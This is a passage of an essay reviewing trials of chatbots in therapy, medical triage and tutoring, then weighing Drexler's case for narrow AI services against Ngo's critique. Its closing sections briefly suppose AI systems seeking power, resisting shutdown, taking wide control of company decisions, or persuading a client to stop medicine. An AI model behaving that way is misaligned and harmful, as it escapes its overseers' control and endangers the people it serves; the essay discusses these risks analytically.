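A more recent trial is smaller but has a more interesting comparison. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 147 adults into three groups for three weeks:

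- 44 used ChatMind, a generative app that led them through structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for a small step that would improve things;
- 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them;
- 43 got no treatment.

Both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group on the main depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale. The chatbots did not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

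Both programs generate their replies, so the trial compares structured with unstructured conversation, not free conversation with a script. The structure had no detectable benefit or harm. More people finished all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), possibly because they could talk about anything, or because the app was familiar and its sessions were shorter. The trial could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. It also excluded anyone who was having psychiatric treatment, so its results don't show how ChatGPT would treat someone seriously ill.

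### People in danger

Therapy trials mostly measure average symptoms, but the worst harm from a chatbot would come from a few conversations with people in crisis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff in the Therabot trial monitored all of the chatbot's responses and contacted participants after an inappropriate reply or a sign of immediate danger. The good results therefore apply to a chatbot with human supervision. Dartmouth's researchers themselves warn that generative chatbots without clinical oversight can become dangerous to people in crisis.

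Joe Braidwood came to a similar view after co-founding Yara AI, a therapy app that drew on the advice of mental health experts. He closed it in 2025 (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him as writing that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "dangerous. Not just inadequate". He thought specialised mental health training had not solved the problem, though this is one founder's judgement rather than a measured rate of harm.

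*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of cases that needed an emergency department, it recommended being seen within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation rose nearly twelvefold if family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

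The exact failure rate is open to dispute, since *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often models appear to fail. But the effect of the family's remarks counts against the view that free conversation is always an advantage. A doctor has to understand what a worried or dismissive relative says, and then often give it little weight. A fixed list of questions about chest pain leaves out the relative's remarks, which is safer in this case.

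For this reason, developers of therapy chatbots already use scripts when a mistake could be fatal, even in products that generate most of their replies. In both versions of Woebot, a classifier flagged messages that suggested users might harm themselves or others, and the chatbot offered those users a list of helplines. The generative version never passed flagged messages to the language model. The classifier flagged at least one message from 17% of people in the scripted group and 25% in the generative group, although the trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or a recent attempt. Some of these flags were presumably false alarms. ChatMind also redirected users to helplines.

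### Good answers that people did not get

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother feeling constantly breathless and exhausted. Some participants discussed the scenario with one of three general chatbots. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search. Everyone then had to say what the condition might be and where to go for help.

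The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). When given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. A GP who worked on the study explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbot users were less likely to name the right condition than people without a chatbot, and no better at choosing where to go for care.

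Accounts from Gavi and the University of Oxford, where Bean works, describe what went wrong:

- People left out important details, often because they did not know which details the model needed.
- The models sometimes misinterpreted what people told them, and slightly different wordings of a question could produce very different answers.
- The models often mentioned the right condition along with bad suggestions, and people failed to pick it out or remember it.

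Only the second of these is mainly a failure to understand language. In the first, the model may understand every word but does not ask for the missing information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes this to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue the text in front of it but not to notice what is missing. Doctors are trained to fill such gaps by taking a history. In a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

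The third failure would disappear if the chatbot ended with one clear, correct recommendation. A script can easily end with a single recommendation, and can also ask about neck stiffness whenever someone reports a sudden severe headache. So two of the three failures came from too little structure rather than too little general knowledge.

Bean and colleagues compared people who talked freely with a chatbot to people who had none, so their result doesn't show that a scripted chatbot would have done better. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites research on deciding how urgently someone needs care, which found that accuracy was moderate and variable for symptom checkers, language models and laypeople. Symptom checkers are usually built around set questions, so these findings don't clearly favor either scripts or free conversation.

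The participants were also healthy people acting out a one-page scenario. A real patient can answer questions the scenario does not cover, but may be frightened and has no doctor's summary to copy from. All three models are now old. The GP writes that studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain, but the strongest current models may well ask better questions.

### A general model that takes a history

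Google's AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is designed to ask such questions. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), its developers had AMIE and primary care doctors each hold text conversations about 149 cases with actors playing patients. Specialists and the actors assessed the conversations. AMIE did about as well as the doctors overall and better in some respects, though the doctors were not used to consulting by text. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which used 100 simulated cases that continued over several visits, AMIE's decisions about treatment and follow-up were no worse than those of 21 doctors.

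Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 models without any medical fine-tuning, but gave the conversation a definite structure:

1. AMIE asks for basic information and the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks.
3. It tests its leading ideas, then summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it.
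4. It presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.
5. It answers remaining questions until the patient wants to stop.

AMIE goes through the phases in a fixed order, but its questions within each phase can vary. Throughout, it keeps an updated summary of the patient and a list of missing information. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study had no instructions to do this.

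One hundred patients talked to AMIE in the five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 who kept the appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors compared AMIE's diagnosis lists and care plans with the clinic's without knowing which were which. They rated the two similar in overall quality but found the clinic's plans more practical and cost-effective.

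The study had no comparison group, so it tested whether the system could work safely in a clinic and cannot show that patients benefited. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have made their own lists more similar to it. A supervising doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Supervisors commented three times, once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

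Two of the 114 patients began the conversation but could not continue because their real concern differed from the one in their records. One wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other mental health, both of which the study had excluded. These are only two cases, and both topics are medical. But the clinic had already screened everyone for a single suitable complaint, so such mismatches would presumably be more common in a service open to the public.

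The clearest evidence about free conversation comes from interviews with 20 of the patients. Some liked that AMIE gave their doctor a specific description of the problem instead of the checklist or questionnaire that clinics usually send. Their doctors also said that AMIE's summaries were often more detailed than standard intake notes. This suggests that free conversation improves history-taking, but patients who volunteer to try a chatbot are likely to enjoy it. A trial could test this by giving half of the patients the questionnaire instead.

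*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a much larger study with Included Health, an American healthcare company. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

### Checking clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has used scripted and generative tools, neither of which talks to patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its electronic records to remind the officers what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40%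 to more than 90% within 12 months.

That is a very large change for fixed rules, but Penda was making other improvements at the same time and had no comparison group. The rules could not cover the variety of patients, and weaknesses remained in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

Penda therefore introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o with detailed instructions and local guidelines. It reads the notes each time an officer finishes a section, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the officer must look at before continuing. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors found that officers who had the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. Several of the researchers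 worked for OpenAI, which made the model, and others for Penda.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

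The AI group kept better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but this didn't clearly help patients. One reason may be that so few treatments failed in either group. Another is that officers often disregarded the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases.

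Both studies compare AI with no AI, and a clinical officer handles all conversation with the patient, so they provide no direct evidence on step 1. They do suggest where scripts fall short. Penda's decision trees worked well for reminders about common conditions but left a gap in history-taking, where AI Consult later made the biggest difference. Woebot's script had a similar weakness, since it could lead people through an exercise but often misdescribed the problem they came with.

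Scripts have worked best when a person does the interpreting, such as a clinical officer who decides whether a reminder applies or a Woebot user who judges her own thoughts. But software can sometimes do some of the interpreting too. Brodeur and colleagues mention an intake tool for online urgent care that combined conventional machine-learning classifiers with hand-written rules, with no language model to hold the conversation. In a review of past cases, its diagnoses and treatment plans were potentially useful.

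## Trials of tutoring systems

Tutoring is the hardest case to reconcile with the argument that useful services need general systems. Programs with little or no understanding of language raised pupils' test scores decades before ChatGPT, and in some experiments they did about as well as human tutors.

### One line of algebra

A *rule-based tutor* contains rules for solving a particular type of problem. Some produce correct steps, and others produce mistakes that pupils often make. Suppose a girl has to solve 3(x − 4) = 9. The correct rules allow her to multiply out the brackets, which gives 3x − 12 = 9, or to divide both sides by 3, which gives x − 4 = 3. One mistaken rule multiplies only the first term by 3, which gives 3x − 4 = 9.

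1. The program applies all its rules to the equation and stores the possible next lines.
2. The girl types 3x − 4 = 9, which matches the mistaken rule.
3. The program shows the message that its authors attached to that rule: "The 3 multiplies everything inside the brackets. What is 3 times −4?"
4. She types 3x − 12 = 9. The program accepts this line and waits for the next one.
5. It updates its estimate of whether she can multiply out brackets, and uses the estimate to choose her next problem.

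The same rules work for any equation of this form, such as 5(x + 2) = 20. If she types 3x − 10 = 9, which matches none of the rules, the program can only mark the line wrong and offer a general hint. It needs no information about football because she has no way to bring it up.

The usual way to estimate what a pupil knows is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. As Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it treats a skill as either learned or not learned, and considers only whether the pupil's answers are right. Let *P* be the estimated probability that the girl already had the skill, *s* the chance that someone with the skill slips up, and *g* the chance that someone without it guesses correctly. After a right answer, the estimate becomes

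*P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*].

If *P* is 40%, *s* is 10% and *g* is 20%, a right answer raises the estimate to 75%, while a wrong one lowers it to about 8%. The program then allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the feedback. If that chance is 15%, the estimate after a wrong answer rises to about 22%, and the program gives her more practice with brackets.

### How much rule-based tutors helped

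In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn published a review of experiments on tutoring by people and by computers. He sorted the programs by how closely they followed a pupil's work, and the slides of VanLehn (2012) illustrate each type. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives his main results, as the gain in standard deviations over learning the same material without a tutor:

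| Tutor | What the pupil gets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | Feedback on the final answer, after working on paper | 0.31 |
| Step-based program | Feedback on every line of working | 0.76 |
| Substep-based program | Questions about the reasoning behind each line | No better than step-based |
| Human tutor | Whatever the tutor thinks will help | 0.79 |

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, proposed that learning gains level off once a program responds to each step of a student's work, which he called the "interaction plateau". Most people in the field had expected the gains to keep growing as the interaction became more detailed.

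Step-based programs can't hold a free conversation, yet their average gain was 96% as large as that of human tutors. This is the best evidence against the weaker version of step 1, that a service without free conversation loses most of its value. The two averages come partly from different experiments, so the exact ratio means little. The human tutors also had few chances to use their wider knowledge, because they were helping with problems whose steps could be listed in advance, though pupils spend a lot of time on such problems.

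Later results for rule-based tutors depend heavily on the test used. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2017) combined 50 evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 75th percentile. The gain was much larger on tests the evaluators had developed locally than on standardised tests, which are less likely to cover exactly what the program taught.

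Large trials in ordinary schools have been less encouraging. Du Boulay (2016) reports that a big American study of the Cognitive Tutors, a family of rule-based programs, found only limited evidence that they beat conventional teaching, although the researchers had little control over how classrooms used them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that maths practice software generally produces gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations in experiments. For a school buying software, that range is much more realistic than 0.76.

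Developers have built most of these tutors for subjects such as maths, physics and programming. Even there, building one takes a lot of work because, as *SingaKids* (2025) points out, people have to supply the subject knowledge by hand. If a type of problem has six steps, with four common mistakes and three levels of hint at each, developers must write 24 messages about mistakes and 18 hints. They also have to find out which mistakes pupils make. A school year covers many types of problem, so the cost resembles that of the aircraft-manual dictionary that contributed to the failure of TAUM's second translation project.

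### AutoTutor's limited conversations

Some early tutoring systems held conversations. AutoTutor, the best known, asked students to explain things in their own words. Its developers and their successors made versions for computer literacy, physics, biology and critical thinking.

Suppose AutoTutor asks which of two skaters, one heavy and one light, feels the greater force when they push off from each other. Lesson writers have listed the points a good answer should contain: the forces are equal, they act in opposite directions, and the light skater speeds up more. They have also listed common misconceptions, such as that the heavy skater pushes harder. The program measures how similar the student's words are to each item, using statistics about which words tend to occur in similar texts. If a point is missing, the program gives a hint. If the hint fails, it asks the student to complete a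 sentence, and finally it states the point itself.

The student can type anything, but AutoTutor chooses its replies from prepared material. If she writes that it's like pushing off from the side of a swimming pool, AutoTutor might give her no credit, even though the comparison is good, because her words are unlike those on the list.

*REAT* (2026) credits AutoTutor with measurable learning gains, so a tutor can use students' explanations without general language understanding. But programs that question students about their reasoning are of the type VanLehn calls substep-based, which did no better than programs that checked each line of a student's work. In subjects where both kinds are possible, limited conversation seems to have added little. VanLehn's review could not show what unlimited conversation would add, because no program could offer it in 2011.

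### Tutors built on general-purpose models

Programs can now offer tutoring, and researchers have tested them in dozens of experiments of very uneven quality. Chung and colleagues examined a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and found that the typical study had only 35 to 37 students in each group. About 70% of the studies that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that judged the favourable meta-analyses fatally flawed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers with designs strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous edition. Individual trials are therefore a better guide than averages across studies.

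Bastani and colleagues ran one of the most influential trials, with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version restricted to tutoring, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI. According to the website Live in the Future, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the group without AI during practice but 17% worse in the exam, while pupils with the restricted version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The pupils with ordinary GPT-4 apparently did worse in the exam because many had copied answers.

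The restrictions prevented harm, but pupils using the restricted AI did not learn detectably more than pupils without AI. A rule-based tutor cannot cause this harm unless its designers let it reveal answers, so the ability to respond to any request is partly a defect in a tutor.

Something similar may have happened at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in many subjects, to teach with or without a tutor based on GPT-4o. The tutor could draw on course materials the instructors had chosen. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only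 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

The trial randomised only thirty instructors, and the effect on grades across all courses was smaller and less certain. Participation also included quizzes and assignments, so some grades may have fallen because students handed in less work, not because they understood less. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that a separate study by the same researcher found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling younger pupils.

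Kestin and colleagues at Harvard found a large benefit from a much more controlled kind of tutoring. Their 194 physics students had one lesson in a good active-learning class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. According to Live in the Future, the students learned between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations more with the tutor, in 49 minutes rather than 60. The researchers had built the tutor for the course, and *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes its prompts as rich in content. They tested the students immediately, on the material of a single lesson. Such tests tend to favour rule-based tutors too.

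*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating VanLehn's comparison with modern programs. The study measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate study, after working with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or no tutor. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. In five of the seven areas tested, the best AI tutor beat the human tutors on average, though choosing the best of several AI tutors after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well AI did. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

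The GRE trial included maths questions and also verbal ones, which rule-based tutors do not usually cover. But exam questions still have definite answers, and no group in the trial used a rule-based tutor.

The most encouraging school trial took place in Sierra Leone. For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini about half the time. After eight weeks of use, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). An outside organisation designed and ran the tests. Pupils who started with stronger maths skills gained more.

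Teachers planned each of these lessons, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The trial shows that this whole arrangement helped, but not how much of the help came from the conversations with Gemini, or whether the same teachers could have done as well with good practice software.

### Comparing conversation with rules

To find out what free conversation adds, researchers would need to compare a generative tutor with a good step-based one. None of the trials above did this, but a few others come fairly close.

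*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a model that Google had fine-tuned for teaching. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from five British schools and used Eedi, a maths website with multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, 91 pupils always got a hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 got a text conversation, either with a human tutor or with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision.

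| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row exaggerates what pupils learned, since a tutor can talk a pupil through a question that is still on the screen. The last row is more informative. In it, pupils tutored by LearnLM did ten percentage points better than those given written hints. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was less certain and could have been due to chance.

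Ten points is a good result for conversation, but the hints were a weak comparison. They were based only on the pupil's final choice, like those in the answer-based programs that did worst in VanLehn's review. A step-based tutor would have identified where each pupil's working went wrong.

LearnLM also had a lot of help. Eedi had already written an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and the software passed this to the model, so the model did not have to diagnose the mistake from scratch. Human tutors checked every message and changed about a quarter of them. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They intervened most often because the model kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on.

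Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial with no such supervision. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose year groups whose weaker pupils would use Khan Academy, a practice website, with Khanmigo, its AI tutor. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, many of which involved other practice software. Over two years, the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Pupils who took part throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14.

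Khan Academy points out that the 0.14 could be a benefit on top of what the other software provided. That is a fair point about the programme as a whole, but it does not show whether Khanmigo contributed. Each hour of practice was worth about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI had found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms, so the results can be explained without any contribution from the AI tutor.

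Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or "idk". The trial therefore tested whether making conversation available helps, and a class that talked to Khanmigo more might have benefited more.

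Chung and colleagues instead gave the same generative chatbot to all 770 pupils in their analysis, who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while an algorithm chose the difficulty for the other half by estimating what each pupil knew. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam without AI. The difference was 0.215 among beginners and almost zero among pupils who already knew some Python.

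Rule-based tutors have long chosen a pupil's next problem, and doing so had about as large an effect in the Taipei trial as the entire Khanmigo programme had on its full-year participants. But the Taipei algorithm was not narrow, because it used a language model to assess how many of the pupils' attempts were serious and whether they were asking the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. Simple knowledge tracing would have shown pupils never learning anything, since they rarely wrote a working program at the first attempt, often because of a typing slip.

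Other researchers have kept the rule-based tutor and changed only the source of the hints. In an experiment described in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), Pardos and Bhandari put hints from ChatGPT into a tutor for algebra and statistics. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports that the learning gains were comparable to those from hints by human tutors. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations from GPT-3 in ASSISTments, a maths homework program. Hints for logic proofs were weaker, with 75% accuracy and poor justifications.

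These experiments suggest that a general model can do much of the work of writing a tutoring system. A teacher could check the hints once and store them, and pupils would then use a tutor that cannot converse. That would be a problem for step 4, because only the developers would use the general model.

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) compares how language models and rule-based tutors adapt to pupils, but does not measure what pupils learn. GPT-4o and two Llama models did not reliably change their teaching in response to pupils' errors and skills, and the paper concludes that such models are unlikely to match the benefits of rule-based tutors. That forecast looks too pessimistic for newer models, given the equivalence with human tutors in the GRE trial.

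### Where a tutor needs open language

Pupils seldom leave the subject in maths lessons. In Sierra Leone, 97.4% of messages were in on-topic conversations. In Tennessee, 9.3% of messages were off-task, including a request for an essay about the history of pizza, which a tutor can decline without knowing the topic. These counts do not measure step 2 exactly, because a question comparing negative numbers with goal difference would count as maths even though it also involves football. Still, a maths tutor probably has to understand few remarks about other subjects.

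A tutoring system more often has to understand an ordinary sentence about maths. One pupil in Tennessee explained that an angle had to be 60 degrees because it was the only one smaller than a right angle. This is good reasoning, but a rule-based tutor that accepts only the number would never receive it. A program like AutoTutor could handle the argument if its designers had anticipated it. A general model can respond without that preparation, though the older results suggest that pupils often learn the procedure just as well from feedback on their steps.

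The evidence on motivation is mixed. Pupils given Khanmigo mostly ignored it, while teachers in Sierra Leone described classes rushing to their Gemini sessions. Novelty, working in pairs and the teachers' efforts could all explain that enthusiasm. A pupil who does not know what to ask also gains little from conversation.

Students can approach an essay question in ways that nobody has listed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote about it with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Students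 with AI also enjoyed the work more.

This is useful evidence that a general model can help with open-ended study, but few trials have tested tutors on writing. In September 2026, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* described a trial in GCSE science, taken by 16-year-olds in England, as apparently the first randomised test of a generative tutor designed for written exam answers. The LearnLM Team warns that success in maths is limited evidence of how well tutors work in history or literature.

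Narrow systems suit tasks where authors can list the acceptable steps and most of the mistakes, such as solving equations, balancing chemical formulas, practising verb endings or working through standard physics problems. For these tasks, general models have so far mainly made tutors cheaper to build and better at handling unexpected answers. Short explanations of a known idea are a borderline case, which AutoTutor could manage with considerable work from its authors.

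A narrow tutoring system is poorly suited to work in which the pupil decides what is relevant, such as a history essay, a discussion of a novel or a project of her own. A pupil explaining why a revolution happened might bring up bread prices, the weather or a religious quarrel, or compare the revolution to a strike at her mother's factory. A tutor has to know something about factories to tell her whether that comparison works.

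## How general a deployed system has to be

A history tutor that has to judge a comparison with a factory strike needs broad knowledge, and so do doctors and therapists. Suppose that the first three steps of the argument hold for these services, and that no narrow model will do the work well. Step 4 concludes that society can have the benefits only by deploying general systems. Whether this follows depends on what is general about a system in use. At least four things can be broad or limited:

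- *knowledge*, meaning the subjects on which the model can interpret and answer what people write;
- *permitted uses*, meaning the requests that the product accepts;
- *power to act*, meaning what the system can do besides writing a reply, such as ordering a blood test or spending money;
- *level of ability*, meaning how well it does things compared with people.

They come in many combinations:

| System | Knowledge | Permitted uses | Power to act | Level of ability |
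|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEO, the weather translator | Weather bulletins | Translating forecasts | Produces translations | Good on routine sentences |
| An assistant for people with diabetes, built on a general model | Nearly everything | Diabetes care | Writes replies | High |
| A general chatbot without tools | Nearly everything | Nearly anything | Writes replies | High |
| A general model running a company's email and bank account | Nearly everything | Nearly anything | Wide | High |

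Steps 2 and 3 are about knowledge. An assistant doesn't need access to the depot's computers to know that bus drivers cannot leave their buses. The argument so far therefore gives no reason to deploy anything like the system in the last row.

Power to act is also the easiest of the four to limit, because a language model produces only text. To book an appointment, the model writes a request in an agreed format, which ordinary software reads and sends to the clinic's calendar. If nobody has connected the calendar, the model cannot make the booking, however persuasive the patient is. But the model's text can still influence what people do. An AI therapist can seriously harm a client without using any tool by persuading her to stop taking her medicine, so cutting off tools removes less of the risk in therapy than in a warehouse.

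### Many services or one general system

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for getting the benefits of advanced AI from limited systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes viewing advanced AI as a set of services that perform tasks, rather than as a single mind with its own goals. It argues that a large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could do whatever a general intelligence could do. Agents that pursue goals would be one kind of product among many, and nobody would have to build an all-purpose agent to get the other services.

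He thought a system could be limited to one task without having limited knowledge. His example was machine translation, which Bar-Hillel had thought would require a universal encyclopedia. By 2019, developers were training translation systems on open-ended text, and knowing more about the world could improve their translations. Systems that knew more still only translated, because their training had rewarded nothing else, and nobody had needed to define translation formally to keep them on the task.

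Drexler also expected dividing knowledge by subject to add little safety. A part of the system that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from training on mathematics, and one that translates histories of chemistry would benefit from training on both chemistry and general history. He therefore expected developers to draw soft boundaries between subjects for efficiency, not as a restraint. In later experiments, models trained without biology also became worse at medicine, which supports his view.

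If translation is typical, step 4 fails in the sense that matters most, because a service could have general knowledge and still be a tool with one use. Drexler called it an open question how many other tasks are like translation. He thought broad knowledge would do no harm in itself in tasks as large as planning a city's transport, but could be enormously dangerous in an autonomous corporation whose only aim was profit.

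Conversation seems to lie somewhere between these cases. The source text largely determines the right translation, whereas a patient can take a consultation almost anywhere, and each remark has many acceptable replies. The translation systems of 2019 had also learned only to translate, while a modern chatbot translates when asked and can write a poem instead. An AI doctor built on the same model is focused on medicine only because it has been told to be.

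The researcher Richard Ngo had discussed these ideas with Drexler at length and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. Three of his arguments are relevant to AI doctors, tutors and therapists.

Many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind as he wrote his reply, and he kept revising that impression. He could not see how one service might understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. A consultation is similar. The useful inference about the woman's Sundays requires knowledge of both church and diuretics at once, so it would be hard to divide between a service for each.

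People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, building one system that has them would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. Doctors, tutors and therapists all have to work out what someone means, already knows and wants.

His remaining argument is that companies will give systems more power to act, because they will want to remove people who slow a system down without improving its decisions. A company could save money by replacing a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, and the system that takes over may have an open-ended goal such as maximising the value of the shares. In medicine, Penda's clinical officers often ignored valid alerts from AI Consult, and a manager who noticed this might well decide that the software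 should order the tests itself.

Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He imagined a program that learned to imitate lawyers from court documents, well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law the way people do. Such a program would be a counterexample to step 3, but AI has not developed that way so far. Michaud and colleagues observed that the best system in any one field is now usually a general one.

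### Why general training won

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that broad pretraining costs *B*, adapting the resulting model to one service costs *A*, and building a narrow model for one service from scratch costs *S*. With *n* services, starting from a general model is cheaper when

*B* + *nA* < *nS*, or *n* > *B* / (*S* − *A*).

If pretraining a general model costs 100 units, adapting it to each service costs 1, and building a narrow model for each service costs 20, the general model is cheaper overall once there are six services. A company that serves thousands of businesses would therefore choose the general model, though a company with one product might still prefer a narrow one. The larger company would make that choice even if every narrow model worked well, so the dominance of general models in the market is weak evidence for step 3.

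Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 he acknowledged that a single general technology was supplying translation, conversation, medical answers and computer code. He did not think this defeated his proposal, because general ability makes it easy to adapt a model to a focused role through further training and instructions. He granted that language models might also make general agents easier to build than he had thought, but he still saw no convincing reason to want such agents.

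Costs after training, by contrast, favour smaller models. A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays to run the model every time a patient writes a message. A small specialised model, such as the smallest MedGemma, can be far cheaper to run, so a developer has a reason to train broadly and then deploy something smaller. The smaller model may still have broad knowledge, because unwanted skills are hard to remove, but it will usually be less capable, and that may matter more for safety than its breadth.

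Developers unified the faculties, as Ngo expected, but most people still use the result as a set of services, which is what Drexler expected. Which of them is right about the future probably depends on how many companies give their general models wide power to act.

### Building only tools

Some people who want to stop work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) propose building only narrow systems until someone can show that general ones are safe. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It can speed up medical research, but it has no general model of the world that includes itself, so they argue that it has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off. They concede that building a separate system for every purpose might cost more, and that many narrow systems working together could start to behave like a general one.

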